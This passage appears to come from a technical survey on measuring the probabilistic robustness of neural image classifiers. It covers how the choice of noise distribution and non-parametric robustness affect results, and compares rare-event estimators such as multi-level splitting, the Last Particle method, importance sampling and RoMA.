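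When $p$ is small, it is also very sensitive to the radius. Doubling the radius of the uniform noise raises $p$ from $2.9\times10^{-7}$ to about 0.6%. Even rounding the radius can change $p$ substantially. *PRBench*'s results tables list the smallest radius as 0.03, but the evaluation uses 8/255, or about 0.0314. If 8/255 were the true radius in the linear example, an estimator run at 0.03 would return $8.5\times10^{-8}$ instead of $2.9\times10^{-7}$. It would appear to be off by 70% even if it worked perfectly.

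Pixel values usually range from 0 to 1. A black pixel cannot get darker, so clipping to this range turns half of its noise values into zero. Uniform noise then brightens each black pixel by $\epsilon/4$ on average. In an all-black picture of 784 pixels with equal positive weights, these shifts add up to $7\epsilon$, well past the boundary at $2.887\epsilon$, so the classifier almost always fails, whereas with equal negative weights it almost never does. Real pictures are less extreme, but most of an MNIST image is black background. A benchmark therefore has to state whether it clips to the pixel range, and whether it does so before or after any limit on the size of the noise.

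### Noise that depends on the picture or on neighbouring pixels

Wang and colleagues distinguish noise whose distribution is the same for every picture from noise whose distribution depends on the picture. Constant vibration or a drift in temperature affects all of a camera's pictures alike, but sensor noise may be stronger in dark regions, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves.

Replacing such noise with its average can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the noise in the linear example has a variance of $\epsilon^2/6$ for daytime pictures and $\epsilon^2/2$ for night-time pictures, which are equally common. The average variance is $\epsilon^2/3$, the same as for the uniform noise, but the average failure probability is about $1.1\times10^{-5}$, roughly forty times as high. Nearly all the failures happen at night.

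Dependence between pixels can matter even more. Suppose a change in brightness adds the same amount, uniform on $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, to all 784 pixels. Each pixel's noise has the same distribution as before, and the noise stays in the same ball. If the weights are equal and positive, the pixels' effects no longer cancel out, so a shift of only $0.103\epsilon$ reaches the boundary and the failure probability rises from $2.9\times10^{-7}$ to about 0.45. If the weights add up to zero, the failure probability falls to exactly zero.

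### Three noises in PRBench

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the distribution matters for trained networks. They tested five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Laplace noise has a sharper peak at zero than Gaussian noise and heavier tails. At radius 0.12, they found these PR values:

| Training | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.07% | 30.6% | 29.79% |
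| Uniform noise | 70.48% | 49.32% | 48.09% |
| Laplace noise | 84.4% | 66.42% | 65.16% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.32% | 70.46% | 69.42% |
| PGD adversarial | 94.85% | 91.54% | 91.29% |

The five networks rank in the same order under all three noises, although the level of PR changes. The choice of noise can still determine whether a network meets a limit on the failure rate, since the standard network fails on about 53% of draws under uniform noise and about 70% under the other two.

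The meaning of a radius of 0.12 is less clear for Gaussian or Laplace noise. Zhang and colleagues state that their training noise stays within the ball and that their test draws come "from the perturbation region". These descriptions leave out the scale of the noise and the treatment of draws outside the ball.

The numbers suggest an answer. If the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise equals the radius and the program clips the draws, the clipped noise at radius 0.08 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.516}\times0.08 = 0.0575$. Uniform noise at radius 0.10 has almost the same one, $0.10/\sqrt{3} = 0.0577$. The PR values at these two settings are also nearly equal:

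| Training | Gaussian, radius 0.08 | Uniform, radius 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.88% | 61.65% |
| Uniform noise | 82.46% | 82.32% |
| PGD adversarial | 96.68% | 96.59% |

Redrawing noise that falls outside the ball, instead of clipping it, would not fit the results at any scale. Redrawn Gaussian noise always has less variance than uniform noise in the same ball, so PR should be higher under Gaussian noise, but it is lower. Clipping also explains why the Laplace results are slightly lower than the Gaussian ones. Laplace noise with a scale equal to the radius has a clipped variance of 0.528 times the squared radius, just above the Gaussian's 0.516. This explanation is an inference from the results, and it assumes that the variance per pixel affects a deep network much as it affects a linear one.

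If the inference is right, PR falls from 47% to 30% mostly because the noise is stronger, and the shape of the distribution matters little. The noise also appears to be independent from pixel to pixel in all three cases. The paper's conclusion that adversarial training keeps PR high under "diverse perturbation distributions" therefore rests on a narrow range of distributions.

Missing details also make it hard to combine figures from different papers. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, report a PR of 36.62% at 0.12 for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which is between the uniform and Gaussian figures above. Their results table doesn't give the noise distribution, and they tested a different trained network, so the difference from those figures could come from the noise, the network or both.

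### Rotations, blur and misspelled prompts

Many real disturbances move, blur or recolour a picture instead of adding independent noise to each pixel. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) calls these functional perturbations, and other papers call them semantic. A function $F_\theta$ transforms the picture, and its parameter $\theta$, such as an angle of rotation, is random. Additive noise is the special case $F_\theta(x) = x + \theta$. Rotating the picture by a few degrees can turn a pixel at an edge from black to white, so the result may lie outside any small $L_\infty$ ball around the original even though a person would barely notice the change.

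One study found that the ranking of networks can reverse when the type of perturbation changes. It tested ResNet-18 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted those for which its method could certify, with 99.99% confidence, a failure probability below 5%.

| Perturbation | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, up to 35° either way | 32.0% | 15.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, up to 30% either way | 84.1% | 35.7% |
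| Gaussian blur, squared radius 0 to 9 | 3.4% | 18.8% |

The certification rule may exaggerate some of these gaps. It counts a draw as safe only if every class probability changes by less than half the gap between the two largest. This is stricter than requiring the predicted class to stay the same, and harder for a less confident network to satisfy. But the ranking also reverses when measured by ordinary accuracy under random draws. The standard network is slightly ahead for rotation, 76.8% to 74.5%, and far behind for blur, 18.1% to 42.9%. On ImageNet, a vision transformer ranked first of four networks under blur and last under changes in brightness and contrast.

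The failure probability depends on how the perturbation parameters are distributed, not only on their range. For example, a network might misclassify an image whenever it is rotated by more than 30° in either direction. If the angle is uniform between −35° and 35°, the network fails on 14% of draws. If the angle is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10°, truncated to the same range, it fails on about 0.2%. Even for a uniform distribution, the result depends on which quantity is uniform. If blur with a radius above 2 causes failure, the failure probability is 33% when the radius is uniform from 0 to 3, but 56% when the squared radius is uniform from 0 to 9. The result can also depend on how the program fills the corners that a rotation leaves empty.

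CC-Cert, which Pautov and colleagues published in 2022, also covers perturbations such as rotation and translation. According to Zhao, it relies on random sampling and treats the network as a black box. To compare it with *PRoA*, a benchmark would have to give both methods the same transformations and the same distribution over the transformation parameters.

Perturbations of text must be defined differently from those of images, because a prompt has no pixels to add noise to. ProTIP, published in 2024, measures the PR of systems that generate images from text. Zhao explains that it randomly changes characters in a prompt, then compares a set of images from the original prompt with a set from the altered one. The distribution must specify how many characters change, which ones, and what replaces them. For example, "A red bus" has seven letters, so replacing one of them with a different letter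 gives $7\times25 = 175$ possible prompts. Treating all 175 as equally likely gives a different PR from favouring typos that hit a neighbouring key. The generator can also produce different images from the same prompt, so measuring PR requires a rule for deciding whether two sets of images differ.

### Who should choose the distribution?

The easiest option is a shared convention, such as uniform noise in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Anyone can reproduce it, and results from different groups become comparable. A convention is enough for comparing estimators, because the estimates and the reference value refer to the same $\mu$. An estimator could do well under one distribution and badly under another, so a benchmark needs several. A convention is a weaker basis for claims about a product, because the usual Gaussian and uniform choices, which Wang and colleagues describe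 as "merely illustrative", are not based on any particular camera.

Zhao wants the distribution to reflect the system's operational profile, a statistical description of the conditions in which the system will work, and the radius to follow from the system's specifications. An engineer could, for instance, photograph a fixed scene many times and measure how the pixels vary. Only a distribution based on the application yields a failure rate for actual use, but Zhao acknowledges that it requires separate modelling for each case, and Wang and colleagues consider it often infeasible.

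Choosing the perturbation distribution is even harder when the failure probability is small. In the linear example with uniform noise, increasing the standard deviation by 5% more than triples $p$. Measuring the noise to within 5% would normally be considered good, but the remaining uncertainty in $p$ could be larger than the error of a good estimator. Rare conditions are also the most likely to be missing from the measurements.

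### The least favourable distribution

Someone who does not know $\mu$ may still be able to name a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions that contains it. Wang and colleagues build on this idea in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) is the lowest PR that any distribution in the set can produce:

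$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\mu}\big(h(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

If every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ stays within the ball, then

$$\mathrm{AR}(x) \le \mathrm{NPPR}(x) \le \mathrm{PR}(x),$$

where PR refers to any one member of $\mathcal{P}$. The right-hand inequality holds because the lowest value in a set cannot exceed any other value in it. The left-hand one holds because PR is never below AR when the noise stays within the ball.

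NPPR can be as low as AR if $\mathcal{P}$ includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, because whenever some perturbation causes a failure, one of these distributions always produces it. Allowing only continuous distributions changes little, because if the failures fill even a tiny region, a continuous distribution can concentrate there. NPPR differs usefully from AR only when $\mathcal{P}$ limits such concentration.

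Wang and colleagues search for the minimum with a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made up of several Gaussian components:

1. The classifier under test stays fixed. In the main version, a small additional network takes the picture's features and its label and outputs the weights, means and covariances of the components.
2. A program draws from the mixture in a space of 128 or 256 dimensions, enlarges the draw smoothly to the size of the picture, and squashes it into the ball.
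3. Training adjusts the mixture so that its draws reduce the correct class's lead over its nearest rival.
4. On the test pictures, the program draws from the finished mixture and counts the share of correct answers, as in crude Monte Carlo.

The enlargement step makes neighbouring pixels change together, so this noise differs from independent noise in structure as well as strength. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, calculated over correctly classified pictures. The AutoAttack column shows the share of these pictures that were still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

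| Network | PR, uniform | PR, Gaussian | NPPR estimate | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.25% | 94.20% | 81.32% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94% | 92.42% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16 | 93.36% | 89.08% | 74.53% | 0.00% |

ResNet-18 ranks first under uniform noise but third by NPPR, while ResNet-50 moves from third to first. The learned noise also shows differences between networks that ordinary noise barely affects. For the four adversarially trained networks in Wang and colleagues' conference slides, PR under Gaussian and uniform noise is at least 99.7%, while the NPPR estimates range from 89.5% to 96.3%.

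Wang and colleagues describe the distribution as learned "from data", but the data are pictures and the network's responses to them, not recordings of noise. The result shows how badly such noise could affect the network, but it is not evidence that any sensor produces it.

### How much depends on the chosen set

NPPR replaces the choice of one distribution with the choice of a set, and the set can matter just as much. The linear classifier with 784 pixels of equal weight illustrates this:

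| Noise allowed inside the $L_\infty$ ball | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise on $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$ only | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| Any noise with mean zero, independent between pixels | $1.9\times10^{-3}$ |
| Independent uniform noise, on $[-0.8\epsilon,\epsilon]$ or $[-\epsilon,0.8\epsilon]$ at each pixel | 0.43 |
| Any noise | 1 |

In the second row, the least favourable noise adds $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each pixel with equal probability, which gives the largest possible variance. In the third row, the mean of the noise can shift by at most a tenth of $\epsilon$ at each pixel, but these shifts add up when they all move the input towards the boundary.

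Ordinary PR also depends on the chosen set of distributions, but its set has only one member. NPPR makes a weaker assumption, because the true distribution need only be somewhere in a larger set instead of being known exactly. Two NPPR values are comparable if they refer to the same explicit set.

The larger problem is that the published estimates depend on how well the search works. A mixture with a few components covers only part of $\mathcal{P}$, and training may not find the worst mixture. Unless the search succeeds, the estimate is too high on average and may not be as conservative as its name suggests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation, and their results show that the second is substantial. A mixture that depends on both the picture and the label can reproduce one that depends only on the label, so its minimum should be at least as low. For ResNet-18 with seven components,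 however, the mixture that depends on both gave 76.27%, while the label-only mixture gave 64.88%. The main results use the version with the higher figure.

The estimate also depends on which network supplies the picture features. The estimate for ResNet-18 is 76.27% with its own features and 86.41% with features from ResNet-50. When each network supplies its own features, ResNet-50 leads ResNet-18 by more than ten points. The lead shrinks to about four points when ResNet-18 supplies the features for both, and to less than half a point when ResNet-50 does. ResNet-50 still ranks first and VGG-16 last whichever of the four networks supplies the features, so those two positions are more trustworthy than the size of the gaps.

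It would be safer to rank networks by running several searches on each one and keeping the lowest estimate. NPPR is harder to use as a target for comparing estimators, because nobody knows the true minimum for a realistic network. A benchmark could instead publish one learned mixture and keep it fixed. The fixed mixture would be an ordinary perturbation distribution with a definite failure probability at each input, and it would test estimators on noise in which neighbouring pixels change together.

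## How sampling methods estimate small failure probabilities

Crude Monte Carlo takes about $100/p$ model calls (runs of the network on one input) to estimate a failure probability $p$ to within ten per cent. Other estimators aim for the same accuracy with far fewer calls. Splitting methods move samples towards failure in stages. Importance sampling draws from a distribution under which failures are common, then corrects for the change. RoMA fits a curve to ordinary draws and extrapolates.

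### Multi-level splitting

Adaptive multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. It relies on the margin score $s$, which reaches zero at failure. Take a series of levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$. A perturbation whose score reaches one level has also passed all the lower ones, so

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s(X')\ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X')\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

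Six factors of 0.1 make a probability of one in a million, and a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate each factor. The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from $\mu$ and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top fraction $\rho$ of the samples reach, or at zero if that score is already positive. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this is the 1,000th highest score.
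3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of samples at or above the level. This fraction is $\rho$ at every stage except the last.
4. Discard the samples below the level and copy survivors at random until there are $N$ samples again.
5. Move each sample at random $M$ times, rejecting any move that takes it below the level.
6. Return to step 2 with the new scores, and stop once the level is zero.

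For $p = 3\times10^{-7}$, the chain would have six factors of 0.1 and a last factor of 0.3.

Step 5 is necessary because step 4 leaves many identical copies. The moves are Metropolis–Hastings steps, a standard way to sample from a distribution when one can compute its density only up to a constant factor. From the current sample $x$, the program proposes a new one, $x'$, from a distribution $g(x'\mid x)$. If $s(x') < L_k$, it stays at $x$. Otherwise it moves to $x'$ with probability

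$$\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\mu(x')\,g(x\mid x')}{\mu(x)\,g(x'\mid x)}\Big\}.$$

For uniform noise and a symmetric random walk, the fraction is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside it, so the program accepts every proposal that stays in the ball and reaches the level.

Very small moves leave the samples close to the copies they started from, while most large moves are rejected. Webb and colleagues adjust the move size separately for each sample. After each round of $M$ moves, the program halves the move size if fewer than 23.4% of the sample's proposed moves were accepted, a target from the theory of random walks, and otherwise raises it by 2%.

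If the samples at each level were independent, each factor would add about $(1-\rho)/(\rho N)$ to the relative variance of the estimate. With $p = 10^{-6}$, $\rho = 0.1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the six factors would give a relative variance of $6 \times 9/10{,}000 = 0.0054$, or a relative error of about 7%. In practice, the samples are generated from a limited number of survivors and resemble one another, so the error is larger and the estimate can be biased.

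More moves reduce this resemblance. On MNIST, Webb and colleagues got acceptable accuracy with 250 moves per level and high accuracy with 1,000, but CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values, needed more moves. On their small collision network, changing $N$ from 1,000 to 100,000 made no noticeable difference. A larger $\rho$ reduces the variance in theory, but in their tests it also biased the estimates for rarer events, so they chose 0.1.

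Running $N$ samples through $K$ levels, with $M$ moves per sample at each level, takes roughly $N \times M \times K$ model calls. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves, each level takes ten million calls. For their largest network, Webb and colleagues reduced $N$ to 300, the most that fitted into memory at once.

The method also needs a stopping rule for inputs where no failure exists, because the level would rise slowly forever without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a cut-off $P_{\min}$, and return zero. One of their experiments used $e^{-250}$, or about $3\times10^{-109}$, which takes 109 levels to reach at $\rho = 0.1$. A result of zero means that the estimate fell below the cut-off, but $p$ itself may still be above it. A positive result is firmer evidence that failures exist, because the run ends with actual perturbations that make the network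 fail.

### The Last Particle method

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a variant that discards one sample, or "particle", at a time. At each step the program finds the particle with the lowest score, makes that score the new level, and deletes the particle. It then copies one of the other $N-1$ at random and moves the copy $t$ times, always keeping it above the level. The run ends when even the lowest score is above zero. Each deletion removes about $1/N$ of the remaining probability, so after $k$ deletions the estimate is

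$$\hat p = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{k}.$$

The theory behind this formula comes from measuring scores on a different scale,

$$\Lambda(\ell) = -\log \Pr\big(s(X')>\ell\big).$$

If the score has a continuous distribution, $\Lambda(s(X'))$ is exponential with mean 1 for any network. The lowest of $N$ independent values is then exponential with mean $1/N$. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the distances of the other values above the lowest are again exponential with mean 1, and so is the replacement's. The level therefore rises in independent steps of average size $1/N$. Failure begins at level $\log(1/p)$, so the number of deletions has a Poisson distribution with mean $N\log(1/p)$. With 100 particles and $p = 10^{-6}$, the mean is about 1,382 deletions.

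The accuracy of the estimate follows from this result. For a Poisson variable $k$ with mean $m$, the average of $z^k$ is $e^{m(z-1)}$. Setting $z = 1-1/N$ gives exactly $p$, so the estimate is right on average. Using $z^2$ instead gives the relative variance,

$$p^{-1/N}-1.$$

At $p = 10^{-6}$, the relative standard error is 12% with 1,000 particles, 100% with 20, and more than 3,000% with two.

Tit and colleagues mostly used two particles. That can be enough to decide whether $p$ is below a critical value, which was their goal, rather than to measure it, and they cap the number of deletions accordingly. With 20 moves per replacement, their ImageNet runs averaged between 1,000 and 1,600 model calls per image. But an estimate from two particles is always a power of one half and is extremely noisy, so a benchmark of estimates would have to run the method with many more.

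For large $N$, the relative variance is close to $\log(1/p)/N$. At $p = 10^{-6}$ this is $13.8/N$, about a quarter of the $54/N$ for ordinary splitting with $\rho = 0.1$. However, the deletions have to happen one after another, which suits graphics processors poorly. Tit and colleagues partly compensate by processing several images at once.

These formulas all assume that a replacement is independent of the particle it came from, which is only approximately true after $t$ moves. One experiment suggests that the approximation can fail badly. Tit and colleagues tested networks that steer aircraft away from collisions, using two particles and 40 moves. In nine cases the method classified $p$ as below $10^{-50}$, although a formal verifier did not certify the property. They attribute these errors to a critical value that was not low enough. But the networks have only five inputs, so if the inputs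 are uniform over a box, a box-shaped failure region with a probability below $10^{-50}$ would have to be narrower than $10^{-10}$ of the box's width in at least one direction. That is finer than ordinary single-precision arithmetic can resolve. It seems more likely that the particles never reached the failure region.

### Turning other noise into Gaussian noise

Tit and colleagues use a move that suits Gaussian noise with mean zero:

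$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x + a\,n}{\sqrt{1+a^2}},$$

where $n$ is a fresh draw of the noise and $a$ sets the strength of the move. Dividing by the square root keeps the variance the same. The move is also equally likely in both directions under the noise distribution, so the program only has to check the score. It adjusts $a$ to keep the rejection rate steady.

Other kinds of noise need a transformation. The program runs the algorithm on a list $G$ of independent standard Gaussian values and converts them into a perturbation before each model call. For uniform noise in an $L_\infty$ ball, the conversion at each pixel is

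$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\big(2\Phi(G_i)-1\big).$$

This works because $\Phi(G_i)$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The 2021 paper mistakenly has $\Phi^{-1}$ here, but *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* gives the correct formula. For uniform noise in an $L_2$ ball in $d$ dimensions, the program draws $d+2$ Gaussian values, divides the first $d$ by the Euclidean norm of all $d+2$, and multiplies them by $\epsilon$. A random rotation can be generated in the same way, since $35^\circ \times (2\Phi(G)-1)$ is a uniform angle between −35° and 35°.

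### Using gradients

Random moves become inefficient when images have many pixels, because most directions barely change the score. For a linear classifier with 784 pixels, a step in a random direction typically changes the score by about 1/28 as much as a step of the same length in the best direction. Back-propagation, which computes gradients during training, can also find that best direction.

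Splitting has to change before it can use gradients, because the usual gradient-based moves require a smooth density and a level is a hard edge. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* replaces the levels with a gradual penalty. Let $V(x) = \max(-s(x), 0)$ be the amount by which a sample falls short of failure, and define

$$\mu_\beta(x) \propto e^{-\beta V(x)}\,\mu(x).$$

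At $\beta = 0$ this is the original noise. As $\beta$ grows, samples far from failure become rarer, until only failures remain. The normalising constant $Z_\beta = \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{-\beta V}]$ falls from 1 to $p$ along the way, and each increase from $\beta$ to $\beta'$ contributes the factor

$$\frac{Z_{\beta'}}{Z_\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}\big[e^{-(\beta'-\beta)V}\big].$$

The program estimates this factor by averaging the weights of the current samples. For example, if three samples fall short by 0, 1 and 2, increasing $\beta$ by 0.5 gives them weights of 1, 0.61 and 0.37, and the factor is 0.66. The program is then more likely to drop samples with low weights, and it replaces the dropped samples with copies of those it keeps.

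The user sets a target for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ stands for the weights, as a percentage of the number of samples. Each time the program raises $\beta$, it does so until the effective sample size falls to the target. In the example, the effective sample size is 2.6, or 86% of the three samples.

The samples then move using the gradient of the log-density. A Langevin move shifts a sample along this gradient and adds random noise. A Hamiltonian move gives the sample a random velocity and simulates its motion over several steps, so it can travel further. Both moves end with an accept-or-reject step that keeps the distribution correct.

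The paper compares the Hamiltonian and Langevin versions with the same algorithm using random moves, which isolates the effect of the gradient, and with Webb and colleagues' code. It counts each gradient as two model calls. On a linear classifier with a known $p$ of $10^{-6}$, gradients reduced the error with few calls, but the advantage disappeared as the number of calls grew. At $10^{-12}$, the gradient versions remained clearly more accurate.

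The difference was larger on real networks. On an MNIST network with uniform noise of radius 0.15, the Hamiltonian version came close to the reference value with 10 moves per stage. Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500 moves per stage to get close, and its estimates varied more between runs. On an ImageNet picture classified by a ResNet-18, their method returned an estimate of zero even with many samples and moves.

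The MNIST results call for some caution for two reasons, though neither explains an estimate of zero. First, the reference value came from a much longer run of the Hamiltonian version itself, although the other methods also approached it as their settings increased. Second, the graphs average the logarithms of the estimates, which makes a noisy method look biased. If half of the runs gave $1.9\times10^{-6}$ and half gave $10^{-7}$, the ordinary average would be $10^{-6}$, but averaging the logarithms would give $4.4\times10^{-7}$.

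### Splitting on a learned score

Some failures have no obvious margin score. For these, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a substitute from examples. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each input into a list of numbers, and a "ruler" measures how close this list is to the lists for known failures. Splitting then proceeds as usual, with the ruler in place of the margin score.

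On 100 MNIST images with an average failure probability of about 0.004, SCARCE had a mean absolute error between $1.1\times10^{-5}$ and $1.5\times10^{-5}$, depending on the ruler. Ordinary splitting, with settings from an earlier paper, had an error of $5.7\times10^{-3}$ and overestimated the average failure probability more than twofold.

This is weak evidence that a learned score is better than the margin score. Wang, Dong and colleagues themselves attribute the overestimate to a badly calibrated threshold in the older method. A probability of 0.004 is also easy to measure. With about 670,000 calls, the same number as SCARCE, crude Monte Carlo would have a relative error of around 2%.

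The learned score looks more useful for their other application, estimating how often users get a language model to break its safety rules. But SCARCE requires labelled examples of failure, and when $p$ is $10^{-9}$, finding any failures is much of the problem.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution $q$ instead of $\mu$, and weights each failure by the ratio of the two densities:

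$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{s(x'_i)\ge0\}\,\frac{\mu(x'_i)}{q(x'_i)}, \qquad x'_i\sim q.$$

The estimate is right on average if $q$ can produce every failure that $\mu$ can. The ideal proposal $q$ is $\mu$ restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single draw would give $p$ exactly, but computing the weight requires knowing $p$.

A good approximation can still save a great deal. Suppose that a linear classifier faces Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel and that the decision boundary is $5\sigma$ away, so that $p = 2.9\times10^{-7}$. Let $q$ be the same Gaussian with its centre moved to the nearest point on the boundary. Half of its draws are failures, and the relative variance is

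$$\frac1n\left(\frac{e^{25}\,(1-\Phi(10))}{p^2}-1\right)\approx\frac{5.7}{n}.$$

About 570 draws give a relative error of 10%, while crude Monte Carlo needs 350 million for the same error. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

Webb and colleagues nevertheless ruled out importance sampling, arguing that it scales poorly with dimension. They named the cross-entropy method, which fits the proposal to samples from earlier rounds. Small errors in that fit multiply across pixels. If the proposal's standard deviation is 10% too large, each pixel multiplies the average squared weight by about 1.015, and 784 pixels multiply it by about 160,000. The estimate in the example would then need more than a hundred million draws. If the standard deviation is only 1% too large, the total factor is 1.16. The objection is therefore much stronger against proposals whose spread must be fitted for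 every pixel than against those that only move the centre.

Moving the centre requires finding the most likely failures. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) finds them exactly for networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero. The method expresses the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solves it for the failure with the highest density. It then excludes the half-space around that point and searches again until no failures remain. The proposal is an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on the points found, because a single Gaussian can give failures in another region enormous importance weights. The method requires access to the network's parameters, and the noise must be Gaussian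 or a mixture of Gaussians. Solving the programs can take too long for large networks.

An adversarial attack is a faster way to look for these points. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses attacks to guide the proposal and reports accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tit and Furon acknowledge that the method depends on the attack's success and cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet. Their results suggest that Webb and colleagues were too pessimistic about small images, but do not answer the objection for large ones.

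Thales' software package can also use attacks to find the most likely failure. It uses this point for importance sampling and for the first-order reliability method (FORM), which treats the boundary as flat. If the point is $D$ standard deviations away, FORM estimates the failure probability as $1-\Phi(D)$ without further sampling. This estimate is exact for the linear classifier above but wrong when the boundary is curved, and extra computation does not reduce the error.

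*Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (Wang, Katsevich and Tong, 2026) accounts for the curvature with a method called GeoIS, which fits a quadratic surface to the boundary at the most likely failure. GeoIS draws a Gaussian position along the surface and then an exponentially distributed distance to either side. Draws on the far side approximate the distribution of failures, and draws on the near side cover any failures that the surface cuts off. If the fit were perfect and half of the draws went to each side, the relative variance would be $1/n$, compared with $5.7/n$ for the shifted Gaussian.

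They also prove an error bound that grows only moderately with dimension, which answers Webb and colleagues' objection more directly. However, the proof assumes a smooth boundary and a single most likely failure. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces with sharp edges, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

Other recent methods come from reliability engineering, the study of how structures and machines fail. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines importance sampling with splitting. It draws from several proposals at once and uses the samples that pass each level to reposition the proposals. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses heavy-tailed proposals, which are less likely to miss a separate failure region. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures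 for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) builds its proposals from normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn a simple distribution into a more complicated one. All three methods learn their proposals from samples, so the effect of small fitting errors would need testing on inputs with hundreds or thousands of pixels.

### RoMA: fitting a curve and extrapolating

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, avoid searching for failures altogether. Their method draws about 1,000 perturbations and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class. If these values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$, the probability that a new one stays below a threshold $\tau$ is

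$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\tau-m}{v}\Big).$$

In one of their examples, the mean is 0.499 and the standard deviation is 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a PR of about 96%.

The values are often not normal. On CIFAR-10, they passed the Anderson–Darling test, a check for normality that gives extra weight to the tails, for fewer than 13% of the test images. For the other images, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value $u$ with $(u^\lambda-1)/\lambda$, or with its logarithm if $\lambda = 0$, and chooses $\lambda$ to make the values as close to normal as possible. It applies the same transformation to the threshold and repeats the test. If the transformed values also fail, it returns "Fail" instead of a number. It returned a number for about 90% of the 10,000 test images in one experiment.

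RoMA also estimates a slightly different quantity from the usual PR. With a confidence threshold of 60%, a wrong answer given with 55% confidence does not count as a failure. Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when confidence is low. A benchmark would have to score RoMA against this definition or adapt RoMA to use the margin score.

RoMA's normality test does not guarantee a sound result for small probabilities, although Levy and Katz say that it does. A sample of 1,000 draws contains almost no information about events with a probability of one in a million. Suppose the network fails on an isolated set of perturbations with a total probability of $10^{-5}$, while all other scores are normally distributed with the threshold six standard deviations away. In 99 runs out of 100, the sample would contain none of the isolated failures. It could then easily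 pass the test, and RoMA would report a failure probability of about $10^{-9}$, which is 10,000 times too low.

Even when the distribution is exactly normal, the estimate of $p$ is still quite uncertain. Suppose the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, so that $p = 2.9\times10^{-7}$. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from 1,000 draws gives a typical error of about 0.12 standard deviations in this distance. Changing the distance by twice that error in either direction gives values of $p$ from about $8\times10^{-8}$ to $9\times10^{-7}$.

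Extrapolation can also overestimate $p$. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), an engineering study of slope collapse, a log-normal curve fitted to ordinary samples gave a failure probability of $2.4\times10^{-3}$, 2.7 times the value from importance sampling. The slope failure was far more common than the failures that matter most for neural networks.

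Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a normal curve may fit the margin score better because, under small perturbations, a network behaves almost like a linear classifier, whose score is approximately normal when there are many pixels. They found that the fit improved as the perturbation radius shrank. But they doubted its accuracy for extremely small probabilities, so they used multi-level splitting to calibrate the results. This avoids running splitting on every input, but it assumes that the normal estimate and the true probability are closely related.

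### What the user has to supply and tune

The estimators differ in how much access to the network they need, and each has settings that affect its accuracy.

| Method | Access to the network | Other requirements | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level splitting | Class scores | Continuous margin score; random moves that suit the noise | Samples $N$, fraction $\rho$, moves $M$, cut-off $P_{\min}$ |
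| Last Particle | Class scores | Continuous margin score; noise expressed through Gaussian values | Particles $N$, moves $t$, strength of the moves, maximum number of deletions |
| Gradient-informed splitting | Class scores and gradients | Noise expressed through Gaussian values by a smooth formula | Samples, moves per stage, target effective sample size |
| Importance sampling | Answers for the draws; often gradients or weights to find failures | Computable densities for the noise and the proposal | Centre and spread of the proposal, number of draws, settings of the search |
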